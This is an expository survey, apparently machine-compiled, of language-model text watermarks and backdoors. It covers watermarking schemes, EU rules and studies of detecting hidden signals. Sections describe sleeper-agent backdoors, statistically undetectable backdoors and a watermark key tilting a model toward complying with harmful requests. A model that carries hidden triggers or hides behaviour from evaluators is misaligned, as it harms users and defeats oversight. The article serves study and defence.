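# Watermarks, Backdoors and the Detection of Hidden Behaviour in Language Models

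## What watermarks and backdoors are, and what they have in common

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's word choices. Readers cannot see it, but anyone who holds a secret string called the key can test a passage for it. A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only when the input meets a hidden condition. AI companies use watermarks to make machine-written text recognisable, while security researchers mostly study backdoors as a threat. But the two subjects share much of their mathematics and some of their researchers, and one branch of the work uses the same technique for both.

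Both terms are borrowed from other fields. *SoK*, a survey of watermarking for AI-generated content (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), traces the watermark to thirteenth-century paper mills, which put thin wire patterns in their moulds so that a sheet showed where it came from. Backdoors came to neural networks from computer security. A New York University team demonstrated them in 2017, under the name BadNets, on a handwritten-number classifier and a stop-sign recogniser, according to Dark Reading's *Companies Borrow Attack Technique to Watermark Machine Learning Models*. The team worried that a firm that pays someone else to train its network may receive one with an extra behaviour built in.

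### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) separates text generation into two steps. First, given a prompt and the tokens already written, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4. This step is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats both steps until it draws a special token that ends the response.

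The random draw of the next word sometimes has several likely outcomes and sometimes only one. After "The weather today was cold and", both "overcast" and "grey" are likely, and a random number determines which one the model writes. After "2 + 2 =", only one continuation is sensible. Both examples come from *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a public explanation by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Christ and colleagues measure how much choice the model had as empirical entropy, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model would have given exactly this response. It amounts to the number of random bits that went into the text. An even choice between two words adds one bit, and a forced word adds none.

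### The key and the pseudorandom function

Ordinarily, nobody records the random numbers used to generate a response. A watermark replaces them with numbers that the key holder can recompute later. It generates these with a pseudorandom function, a standard object in cryptography. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, and the same input always gives the same output. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function's outputs from those of a truly random function, even if the algorithm can obtain outputs for any inputs it chooses. The key must be long enough to resist guessing. According to lecture notes from MIT, it needs at least λ bits to keep an attacker's chance of success below 2<sup>−λ</sup>, where λ is the security parameter chosen by the designer.

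In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a watermark he proposed while on leave at OpenAI. It replaces some of the model's randomness with the output of a pseudorandom function, leaving a statistical signal that anyone with the key can detect. This need not make the text worse. Suppose the model gives "overcast" probability *p* and "grey" probability 1 − *p*. The software feeds the key and some of the context into the function, reads the result as a number *u* between 0 and 1, and writes "overcast" if *u* ≤ *p*. Over all possible keys, *u* is spread evenly, or so nearly that no efficient test can tell the difference, so "overcast" still appears with probability *p*. Such a watermark is called distortion-free because, averaged over keys, it leaves the probability of each next token unchanged. The key holder can still recompute every *u* and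 see that the word choices match these numbers more closely than chance would explain.

Christ and colleagues define a watermarking scheme as three procedures: one makes a key, one writes text with it, and one takes a text and the key and returns true or false. The third must almost never return true for text that someone wrote independently of the key, a property they call soundness. It must also return true for watermarked text that contains enough entropy. The entropy condition is unavoidable because, when only one answer is possible, there are no choices in which to embed a signal.

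### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

A backdoor's trigger is the input feature that activates it, and its payload is what the model then does. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, illustrate the danger with a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has held back and finds the promised accuracy. But the firm has built in a backdoor, so that a tiny change to any application, say in the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval. The firm could then sell that change to applicants. The bank's spot checks would almost certainly miss the backdoor, because inputs with the change almost never occur by accident.

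Formally, their backdoor is a pair of algorithms. The first trains a model *h̃* and also returns a backdoor key. The second uses that key to turn any input *x* into a nearby input *x′* that receives the opposite classification, *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*), with the two classes written as 1 and −1. Many simpler backdoors have one fixed trigger, such as a phrase, and anyone who sees it work can reuse it. By contrast, in one of their constructions, seeing many triggered inputs does not make someone any better at producing a new one.

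Networks can hold such behaviours because they have spare capacity. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) attributes backdoors to over-parameterisation, which lets a network learn the trigger pattern as well as its proper task. The best-known case in language models is the sleeper agent, a model trained to behave well until a cue in its context triggers harmful behaviour.

The payload can also be harmless. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (2024) describes a version of the Llama 2 model that responds to a trigger phrase with a set signature and then carries on with its instructions. This lets a customer check whether a provider did the training it charged for. The signature never appeared across 100 prompts without the phrase. That result is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a backdoor that wrongly produced the signature on two or three prompts in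 a hundred could still have passed.

The same trick can produce an ownership mark, a hidden feature that lets a maker prove where a model came from. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) reasons that only the provider is supposed to know the backdoor, so being able to trigger it is evidence of origin. The owner checks a suspected copy by sending it the secret inputs and looking for the prearranged outputs. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) explains that this requires no access to the model's internals. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) calls backdooring a prominent way to mark a network. Beat Buesser, a security researcher at IBM, told Dark Reading that malicious poisoning and this kind of marking are "two sides of the same technique" and differ mainly in the user's goals.

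Methods have also passed in the other direction, from data hiding to backdoors. *Data Hiding with Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of methods for concealing information in media, predicted that people would inevitably use those methods to plant invisible backdoors. This exchange has made the terminology confusing. Many papers also use "watermark" for an ownership mark, which identifies a model, whereas a text watermark identifies text.

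### What "undetectable" means

Whether someone can find a hidden signal depends on what they are allowed to examine. Black-box access means only sending inputs and reading outputs. White-box access means reading the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its internal activations. Goldwasser and colleagues use these terms to describe the searcher's access, but much of the older literature uses them to describe the attacker's. Reading the weights is little help in finding an ordinary text watermark, because the same weights produce marked and unmarked text, depending on where the serving software gets its random numbers.

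Cryptographers make "undetectable" precise by imagining a test *D* that examines an object and returns either "altered" or "unaltered". The object might be a stream of responses or a complete set of weights. The test's advantage is the difference between how often it returns "altered" for altered objects and how often it does so for unaltered ones:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(D)=\Big|\Pr\big[D(\text{altered})=\text{“altered”}\big]-\Pr\big[D(\text{unaltered})=\text{“altered”}\big]\Big|\;\le\;\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

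A test that flags 70 per cent of altered objects and 20 per cent of unaltered ones has an advantage of 0.5. A test that flags everything has an advantage of zero, even though it catches every altered object. The right-hand side is a negligible quantity, which means it eventually falls below 1/*q*(λ) for every polynomial *q*. The limit has to be this strict because small advantages add up. Someone with an advantage of 0.01 on each fresh response from a watermarked model will be nearly certain that it is watermarked after some tens of thousands of responses. An advantage of 2<sup>−128</sup> stays useless after any number of attempts that a computer could make.

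Most of the theory applies this inequality to every *efficient* test, one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in λ. Christ and colleagues do so for watermarks, and they let the test choose its prompts as it goes and consult the original model for comparison. Goldwasser and colleagues do so for backdoors, in a black-box and a white-box version. Or Zamir co-wrote both papers, so the similarity between their definitions is not a coincidence. Aaronson calls the wider project of putting cryptographic functions inside or on top of AI models "neurocryptography", according to a lecture announcement from the Stanford Mathematics Research Center (2023).

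A stronger requirement is that no test, however long it runs, can tell the watermarked model from the original. Sound text watermarks cannot meet it if the model answers enough queries under one key of limited length. Christ and colleagues prove this with a brute-force search, in which the tester collects responses from the original model and the suspect one, then runs the detector on both sets with every possible key. If the suspect model is watermarked, the detector with the true key flags many of its responses and hardly any of the original's. For a 128-bit key and a detector that catches half of the watermarked responses, their formula gives a requirement of only 5,120 responses from each model. But the tester must also try some 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> keys, which no computer will finish, so the watermark is protected only by the amount of computation the search takes.

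Backdoors can be hidden better than watermarks, at least in some networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how to plant a backdoor that cannot be reliably detected from the complete weights, even with unlimited computing power. The backdoor is a secret vector which, added to any input, gives a different input that the network maps to almost the same output. Honestly trained networks of this class also contain such pairs of inputs, though nobody can find them efficiently, so finding a pair with unlimited computing power would not prove that the trainer had planted a backdoor. A watermark cannot be hidden this way, because soundness requires its pattern to be rare in ordinary text. The result is limited to feedforward networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and whose later layers roughly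 preserve distances, and the bound on a test's advantage is small rather than negligible. The same vector also serves as an ownership mark, which a verifier can check with two queries.

"Undetectable" often means only that users do not notice. Anthropic calls its watermark "undetectable to the reader", and its evidence fits that claim: its own internal tests, and a Google DeepMind experiment in which users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no significant difference between marked and unmarked responses. These ratings don't show whether a statistician with a hundred thousand responses could detect the watermark. Even a proof that a watermark is distortion-free covers only one response at a time. Zhao and colleagues imagine an image watermark that makes a model produce only excellent pictures of dogs. Each picture would pass inspection, and the fault would be visible only across many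 pictures. In backdoor research, Goldwasser and colleagues complain that earlier experimental papers also used "undetectable" colloquially, which led to a cat-and-mouse game between new backdoors and new detectors.

### Side by side

The table sets an ordinary text watermark beside the two uses of a backdoor.

| | Text watermark | Backdoor as ownership mark | Malicious backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
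| Where the signal sits | In the output; the serving system puts it there as it draws each token | In the weights | Usually in the weights; a provider could also build one into the serving system |
| Always on or conditional | Always on, wherever the text leaves a choice of words | Conditional on a trigger | Conditional on a trigger |
| Effect on what the text says | Decides between suitable words; the meaning stays the same | None until the trigger appears, then a prearranged harmless output | None until the trigger appears, then the payload |
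| Harmful payload | No | No | Yes |
| The secret | A key for checking text | The trigger inputs and their expected outputs | The trigger, or a key that makes triggers |
| Who holds it | The provider, which may let others use a detector | The model's maker | Whoever planted the backdoor |
| Disclosure | Providers can announce the watermark and still keep the key | The maker may announce the mark, or reveal it only in a dispute | None |

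All three columns involve secrecy and a key, or something that serves as one. The ordinary text watermark differs in having no trigger and no harmful payload, so it should not be called a backdoor. It is also easier to search for, because an always-on pattern leaves some trace in every long response and evidence builds up with each query, while a backdoor leaves no trace in the outputs until somebody happens on the trigger.

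Disclosure is the least technical row, and it depends entirely on the provider. Anthropic has published what its watermark does and who may use the detector, in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* and elsewhere, though the method did not require it to. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg observes that the text carries no visible label and that customers cannot turn the mark off. The watermark is applied in the serving system, at the step where software picks the next token. A provider could change that step for a different purpose without altering the weights that an outside evaluator had examined.

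If a provider can alter every output without readers noticing, an outside evaluator might also miss an alteration that nobody had announced. That evaluator would have less information than the imaginary test *D*, which is built with knowledge of what kind of alteration to look for and what an unaltered object looks like. Real evaluators may have neither a description of the change nor a clean reference model, meaning a version without the change, for comparison.

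## How a text watermark hides a signal in word choice

The best-known text watermarks all compute secret numbers from a key and the last few tokens, without changing the model's weights. They differ in how they use those numbers to pick the next token, which determines how quickly the signal builds up and how much the watermark disturbs the text.

### The green-list watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the green-list watermark, which is the easiest scheme to follow. Before each new token, the software seeds a random number generator with the key and the previous token, then uses it to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks arbitrary, but anyone with the key needs only the text to reproduce it later.

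In the strictest version, the software never picks a red token. If the two lists are the same size, a person who doesn't know the lists will use a red token about half the time, so sixteen green tokens in a row are strong evidence of a watermark. But the ban makes the text worse when only one next token fits. After "Barack", a model gives nearly all its probability to "Obama", and sometimes "Obama" will be on the red list.

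The practical version therefore favours green tokens without banning red ones. A language model first gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and the software converts these scores into probabilities. The watermark adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, which multiplies the token's probability by *e*<sup>δ</sup> before the software rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With δ = 2, a value the team used in its tests, the factor is about 7.4. The watermark mostly affects choices where the model considers several tokens likely. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green word's probability rises from 50 to 88 per cent. But if the model gives 99 per cent to a red word and 1 per cent to a green one, the red word still appears 93 per cent of the time.

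To check a text, the key holder rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. Let *T* be the number of tokens in the text, *g* the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and *G* the number of green tokens found. Someone writing without the key should produce about *gT* of them, with a standard deviation of √(*Tg*(1 − *g*)). The score *z* measures how many standard deviations the count lies above that expectation:

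$$z=\frac{G-gT}{\sqrt{T\,g\,(1-g)}}$$

With *g* = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If a text has 130 green tokens, *z* is 30 divided by 7.1, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000. At that rate, a detector would wrongly flag about 30 of every million human-written passages.

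This calculation treats every token as an independent trial, which is inaccurate when phrases repeat. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that mentions Barack Obama forty times gets forty green tokens from a single chance assignment. The team therefore counts each repeated phrase only once.

In the team's main test, the language model OPT-1.3B wrote about 500 continuations of news text, each 200 tokens long, with half the vocabulary green and δ = 2. The continuations averaged 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4 per cent of the continuations passed the threshold. The detector missed mostly low-entropy passages, typically ones in which the model had reproduced a memorised human text almost word for word. When the team set aside the quarter of the texts with the least entropy, the detector caught all 375 of the others.

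The green-list watermark's weakness is that it is not distortion-free. Even averaged over all keys, it changes the model's probabilities and makes unlikely words somewhat more common. In the earlier example, the model gives one word a probability of 99 per cent and another 1 per cent. If each is as likely to be green as red, nothing changes when their colours match. When they differ, the unlikely word's probability falls by less than one percentage point if it is red, but rises to 7 per cent if it is green. Its average over all keys is about 2.3 per cent, more than double what the model gave it.

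### Aaronson's rule

Aaronson's scheme, which dates from 2022, avoids this bias. He gave the rule in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023). For each candidate token *i*, the software feeds the key, the last few tokens and the candidate itself into the pseudorandom function, and reads the result as a number *r<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1. The model has given the candidate probability *p<sub>i</sub>*. The software then picks the candidate with the largest value of

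$$r_i^{\,1/p_i}$$

Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and their keyed numbers are 0.5 and 0.7. The first token's value is 0.5<sup>1/0.6</sup>, or about 0.32, and the second's is 0.7<sup>1/0.4</sup>, or about 0.41. The scheme picks the second token because its value is larger, even though the model gave it a lower probability. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power brings it closer to zero, so an improbable token needs a keyed number very close to 1 to be picked.

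This handicap is exactly the right size. In the example, the second token wins whenever *r*<sub>1</sub> is smaller than *r*<sub>2</sub><sup>1.5</sup>. If *r*<sub>1</sub> is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that happens with probability *r*<sub>2</sub><sup>1.5</sup>. The average of *r*<sub>2</sub><sup>1.5</sup> over all values of *r*<sub>2</sub> is 1/2.5, which is 0.4, the probability the model gave the token in the first place. The same argument works for any number of candidates. Token *i*, with keyed number *r*, beats a rival *j* with probability *r*<sup>*p<sub>j</sub>*/*p<sub>i</sub>*</sup>. It must beat all its rivals at once, and their probabilities add up to 1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*, so

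$$\Pr[i\text{ wins}]=\int_0^1 \prod_{j\neq i} r^{\,p_j/p_i}\,dr=\int_0^1 r^{(1-p_i)/p_i}\,dr=p_i$$

The detector cannot compute the token probabilities without the prompt, but it needs only the keyed number *r* of each token, which it can recompute from the key and the text. Aaronson's score is the sum of ln(1/(1 − *r*)) over all tokens. In unmarked text, each token adds 1 on average. In marked text, a token that the rule picked from two equally likely candidates adds 1.5 on average, and one that it picked from four adds about 2.1. A token that was the only possibility adds 1 on average, as in unmarked text, so it contributes nothing to the signal.

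Aaronson also proved that the number of tokens the detector needs grows with 1/*d*<sup>2</sup>, where *d* is the average entropy per token, and with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the tolerated chance of error. Halving the entropy therefore quadruples the length required, while a much stricter error limit adds comparatively little. Aaronson reports in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that Hendrik Kirchner's prototype at OpenAI gave a reasonable signal from a few hundred tokens.

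The designer also has to decide how many tokens go into each keyed number. Aaronson used runs of five. With very short runs, the watermark would favour the same few word pairs so often that a reader might notice. Changing one word would alter the numbers for many later tokens if the runs were very long. Because the score is a sum over short runs, the watermark can still be detected after someone inserts a few words or reorders some sentences. Aaronson had no defence against translation or complete paraphrasing by another model.

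The rule also leaves no randomness once the key is fixed, so the software always picks the same token when the recent tokens and the model's probabilities are the same. For more variety, Aaronson suggests blending in some ordinary random sampling, though this weakens the signal.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind scheme published in *Nature* in 2024, keeps some true randomness and adds the key through a knockout tournament. *Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it briefly. The software computes a seed from the key and the preceding tokens, then uses the seed to assign every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each round of the tournament. It draws candidates at random according to the model's probabilities, and in each match the candidate with the higher number advances.

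A tournament with four candidates has two rounds. The words and probabilities below come from slides by Raschka (2026) and continue the sentence "The weather today is cold and". The keyed numbers are made up for the example.

| Token | Model's probability | Keyed number, round 1 | Keyed number, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 1 | 0 |
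| cloudy | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the four draws are grey, overcast, grey and gloomy. Words can repeat, and likely ones often do. In round 1, overcast beats the first grey and gloomy beats the second, both by 1 to 0. In round 2, overcast beats gloomy, again by 1 to 0, so the model writes "overcast". If two candidates have the same number, the software picks one at random.

The detector looks up the keyed numbers for each word in the text and averages them over all words and rounds. The average is about one half for text from someone without the key, because zeros and ones are equally common, and higher for text from the tournament, because a 1 helps a word win. If the model is certain of the next word, all four draws are the same word, so it wins whatever its numbers are and adds no signal.

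Like Aaronson's rule, this kind of tournament leaves the average probabilities unchanged. Before anyone computes the keyed numbers, the two candidates in a match are equally likely to have the higher one, so the winner is distributed like a single random draw from the model. The same is true of the winner of the final. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) explains that when the same short run of preceding tokens recurs, SynthID-Text samples the next token without the watermark, so that a repeated phrase does not trigger the same preference each time.

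Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to part of the live traffic of Gemini, Google's chatbot, and found no significant difference in user ratings. Anthropic reports that human raters in a separate controlled study saw no difference in quality when they compared marked and unmarked answers side by side.

### Who marks text now, and why

Google integrated SynthID into Gemini's production system and open-sourced its text watermark, according to InfoQ (2026). In May 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) warned that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet" for identifying AI-generated content.

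Other companies followed in 2026, mainly because of European law. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act imposes two main duties, which the law firm Faegre Drinker sets out in *EU AI Act* (2026). Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Those who use such systems must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest. The European Commission published its guidelines on 20 July, and the article took effect on 2 August, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that providers can adequately show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Anthropic counts around 190 signatories to the code.

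The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", a qualification that matters for text. A provider can attach signed metadata to an image file, but copied text loses any metadata and keeps a pattern in its words. The compliance website ComplianceHub calls text "genuinely harder than media" and regards a mark that survives editing and paraphrase as an open technical problem. It gives 2 December 2026 as the end of the grace period for systems already on the market in August.

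Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text. The company applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way yet to limit it to one region. It has since extended the watermark to older models, some well over a year old. Anthropic warns that the watermark may be unreliable on six of these older models when a developer changes temperature or two related settings, which control how varied the random draws are. Only approved organisations can use its detector, such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, along with some businesses that must check their own output.

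OpenAI had a working watermarking prototype in 2022, and Aaronson hoped that future GPT models would use it. The company introduced text watermarking for users on 5 October 2026. Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (2026) reports that the system, textGrain, covers eligible output from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, and that developers elsewhere can switch it on through the API. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations, and the company is giving researchers access to its detector first. Southern's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests show editing can weaken the mark.

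### How much the mark can reveal

Detecting a watermark requires enough text and enough freedom in word choice. Under the green-list formula, if 65 per cent of the tokens in a text are green, where chance predicts 50, the score reaches 4 after about 180 tokens. If the subject leaves fewer choices and only 55 per cent are green, the score takes 1,600 tokens to reach 4. A short reply may therefore carry the watermark without giving a detector enough evidence to report it.

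Factual text also carries little of the watermark's signal, because few of its words could have been different. The signal is sparse in code too, since swapping one term for another may break the program, though comments and arbitrary names leave some room. When Claude corrects only the grammar of a person's draft, the watermark can appear only in those few corrections. A translation, however, carries the full watermark, because Claude chooses every word.

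A positive result therefore means something narrower than "a machine wrote this". Axios, in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), points out that a press office could add an AI watermark to its own human-written release by asking Claude to translate or tidy it. A negative result is even less informative, because the text may be human, or it may be short, heavily edited, or from another company's model. Anthropic's detector cannot recognise other companies' watermarks, which use different keys and sometimes different methods.

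As described so far, all three schemes show only whether a text is marked. That makes them one-bit marks, although researchers often call them "zero-bit" because the text carries no message beyond the presence of the mark. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) uses this term for the green-list scheme. A provider could use the same schemes to carry a message by using different keys for different purposes. If each of 1,000 customers had a separate key, a detector could try all 1,000 on a leaked document and see which one matched. At a threshold of *z* = 4, trying 1,000 keys on an unmarked document would produce a false match about 3 per cent of the time, so the provider would have to set a stricter threshold, which would take more text to reach.

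Anthropic states that nobody could use its watermark or the key to recover information about a person, their organisation or their chats. The design it describes is consistent with this, since a single key used for everyone's text contains nothing specific to a customer. But the claim depends on how Anthropic assigns its keys, and Desyatirikov notes that the company has not disclosed the watermark's parameters. A reader cannot tell from one marked response whether its key is used for the whole service or for a single account.

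### Effects on answers and actions

Anthropic also claims that its watermark has no practical impact on the quality or content of Claude's output. Its internal tests and Google's user ratings are good evidence that readers won't notice a difference, but weaker evidence about agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software. Agents do this through tool calls, short pieces of text that name a program and supply its inputs. A small change in the wording of a tool call can change what the agent does, and thumbs-up ratings of chat responses don't measure that effect.

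Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax*, published on 17 September 2026, made the most direct challenge. Lasso ran six models with and without SynthID-Text, in the configuration that preserves average probabilities. It compared the paired runs to see whether the models refused harmful requests, kept refusing under prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads), and made the right tool calls. The watermark changed whether tool calls were correct and weakened refusals under prompt injection. On some models, it changed behaviour more often than a change of temperature did. The effects varied with the model and the watermark key.

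Lasso reports paired disagreement as well as overall scores because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a model faces 100 harmful requests, and the watermark makes it comply with eight it would have refused and refuse eight it would have complied with. The refusal rate stays the same, but sixteen requests get a different kind of answer. Lasso calls the watermark's effect on behaviour "sampling drift".

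None of this contradicts the proof that the scheme is unbiased, because the proof averages over all keys and a provider uses particular ones. Take a model that refuses a certain request 90 per cent of the time, and suppose a single token decides between refusing and complying. In a one-round tournament with two draws, the result depends on the keyed numbers:

- If the refusal token has a 0 and the compliance token a 1, the model refuses only when both draws are refusals, which happens 81 per cent of the time.
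- If the numbers are the other way round, it refuses 99 per cent of the time.
- If both tokens have the same number, it refuses 90 per cent of the time, as before.

These average exactly 90 per cent over all keys, but anyone who sends this request to a model with the first kind of key is almost twice as likely to get a harmful answer as with no watermark. Further rounds can move the probability further from its starting point. Under Aaronson's rule, one key in ten makes the model comply every time in this context, and the other nine make it refuse every time. If a thousand people sent the same request, ordinary sampling would give about a hundred a harmful answer, whereas a fixed key would give one to all of them or to none.

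The tilt changes with the preceding tokens, so it should mostly cancel out across varied requests. It is more likely to matter when important decisions keep following the same few tokens. For example, an agent's software might place identical formatting before every tool call. With a single key, the watermark could then slightly favour the same tool in task after task.

The same arithmetic applies to Lasso's paired comparisons. If a model refuses a request 90 per cent of the time, two unmarked runs will differ on whether it refuses in 18 per cent of pairs, because they draw different random numbers. Averaged over keys, an unbiased watermark produces the same 18 per cent. So disagreement between marked and unmarked runs shows harm only if it exceeds the disagreement between two unmarked runs, or if most of the changes go in the same direction. This makes the weakened refusals the more serious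 finding. But Lasso found that the effect depended on the key, so its results do not establish that SynthID-Text makes models less safe in general. Lasso also sells security products for AI agents and stands to gain if customers worry about this problem.

The academic study *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) had already found similar effects with other schemes. It tested green-list watermarking and Aaronson's rule, which it calls Gumbel watermarking. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, four models consistently scored lower with either watermark than without one, and the drop was larger with the green-list scheme. Safety changed in different directions in different models. Under green-list watermarking, some models gave up to 200 more harmful responses about economic crime and 75 more about malware, while Phi-3-Mini appeared safer, apparently because it had become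 more cautious generally.

The green-list results are consistent with the mathematics, because that scheme raises the probability of unlikely tokens, which in a well-trained model are often wrong or unsafe. The drop under Aaronson's rule is harder to explain, because that rule preserves every probability when averaged over keys. A few keys may have happened to favour worse tokens, or the rule's fixed choices may have interacted badly with repeated contexts. Testing many keys could help distinguish chance from a general fault in the rule.

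Desyatirikov lists two further studies from 2024, one in which watermarks reduced performance on practical tasks and another in which they made models worse at following instructions. *AgentMark* (2026) warns that directly biasing an agent's action probabilities can cause shifts that compound over long tasks, until the agent drifts off course or fails. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of a changed decision, about 40 per cent of 50-step runs would contain at least one. An unbiased watermark leaves the probabilities at each step unchanged on average, but a particular key can still change what the agent does in a particular run.

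On this evidence, Anthropic's claim holds for people who read Claude's text but remains unproven for people who let Claude act on their behalf. The company could settle much of the question by running its refusal and tool-use tests with the keys it actually uses and publishing the results alongside the unmarked model's. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because, as Desyatirikov observes, they have no unmarked version of the same model.

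## Whether a watermark can be noticed without its key

A text watermark is about the easiest hidden signal for an evaluator to find, because researchers have published how the main schemes work and the evaluator lacks only the key. In 2024, two teams showed that a tester who can choose the prompts can usually detect the watermark without the key.

The tests repeatedly get the model to write the same few tokens before a choice, so the watermarking software computes the same secret numbers and favours the same options each time. Even a distortion-free scheme does this when it uses a single key.

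### One prompt asked 100 times

Suppose a tester asks a model to write "My choice is" followed by either "apple" or "pear", and the unmarked model would give each fruit a probability of one half. The tester sends the prompt 100 times, each time in a new chat.

| How the software picks the fruit | Apples to expect in 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | About 50, and nearly always between 40 and 60 |
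| Green list with δ = 2 | About 88 or 12 if the fruits are on different lists, otherwise about 50 |
| One-round tournament with two draws | About 75 or 25 if the fruits have different keyed numbers, otherwise about 50 |
| Aaronson's rule | 100 or 0 |

Answering "apple" 100 times out of 100 would not prove that a model is watermarked, since it may just favour apples. The tester changes the words just before the fruit and asks another 100 times. An unmarked model should keep roughly the same preference, but a watermark would use new secret numbers, and the number of apples might drop from 75 to 25. By chance alone, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about 7, so a drop of 50 is very strong evidence that the new words affected the choice.

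The new words might still affect the model's own preferences. To check this, the tester also varies the text before the few tokens that the watermark uses. A preference that changes with those tokens but not with the earlier text is hard to explain without a watermark.

### Three tests for three families

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, turned this idea into a test that needs only a model's written answers. They asked models to complete a sentence with one of four fruits, using ten openings such as "I bought" and nine digits, which the model repeated just before the fruit. With 100 answers for each combination, the test takes between 8,000 and 9,000 queries. A green-list watermark makes the digit shift the answers in the same direction whatever the opening. The team shuffled the table of results 10,000 times to estimate the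 p-value, the probability of a pattern at least this consistent if the model has no such watermark, and counted anything below 0.05 as a detection.

Their second test is for watermarks that take secret numbers from a fixed list and start each response at a random place in it. The same prompt and starting place always give the same text, so a list with *K* starting places allows at most *K* different responses to a prompt. After *n* queries, the expected number of different responses is

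$$R(n)=K\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{n}\right)$$

The team asked for 1,000 continuations of "This is the story of", each 50 tokens long. An unmarked model should write 1,000 different ones. For a watermarked model, the formula predicts about 251 different continuations if the list has 256 starting places and about 791 if it has 2,048.

Other schemes keep a record of the token runs they have already marked and sample normally when one recurs. This protects the average quality of the text but makes the record itself detectable. In the third test, a model chooses between two fruits 75 times with the relevant run on record and 75 times after the record has cleared. If the two sets of answers follow different probabilities, the record is affecting the model's choices.

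Gloaguen and colleagues tried the tests on seven open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Typically, each test detected only its own family of watermarks. But the green-list test missed two of eight settings on Qwen2-7B, and on Llama2-13B it detected one common setting in only 54 per cent of runs. On unmarked models, most combinations of model and test produced no false alarms, and the worst produced them in 10 per cent of runs. At late-2024 prices for GPT-4o, the green-list test cost less than $3 and the other two less than 30 cents each.

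SynthID-Text appeared after the team had finished the first version of its work, so it was a fair trial of whether the green-list test would work on a new scheme. The test detected SynthID-Text on the open model Gemma-7B, with a median p-value of 0.000 over 100 runs. The team had to adjust only the run of repeated digits, making its length exactly match the number of tokens the watermark uses as context. With a longer run, the same context would occur twice within a response, and SynthID-Text does not apply the watermark the second time.

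### A single test for many schemes

*Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) presents a single method, Water-Probe, meant to cover all these schemes. It uses two questions with overlapping answers, such as one asking for a populous country and one for a country with a large land area. Before each answer, the model writes a meaningless prefix such as "D seven tiger". Changing the prefix changes a watermark's secret numbers. If the change makes "India" more common and "China" less common for the first question, it should do much the same for the second. In an unmarked model, shifts are mostly noise and should not match between the two questions.

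The team measured the match on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical shifts. With 50 prefixes and 200 answers for each, unmarked models averaged 0.03, green-list models 0.42 and models using Aaronson's rule 0.85. Aaronson's rule was the easiest to detect, even though it is distortion-free, because it always makes the same choice under one key. A second version of the test, in which the model generates its own random prefix, also detected the fixed-list schemes. It detected all eight watermarks on all nine models but needed at least 10,000 samples, while the first version could work with 1,000.

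Neither version flagged an unmarked model in the main experiment, but this covers only 18 results. Even if they were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15 per cent. The team also estimated the random variation in each score from just three repetitions, so its most extreme z-scores, some in the thousands, should not be read as exact probabilities.

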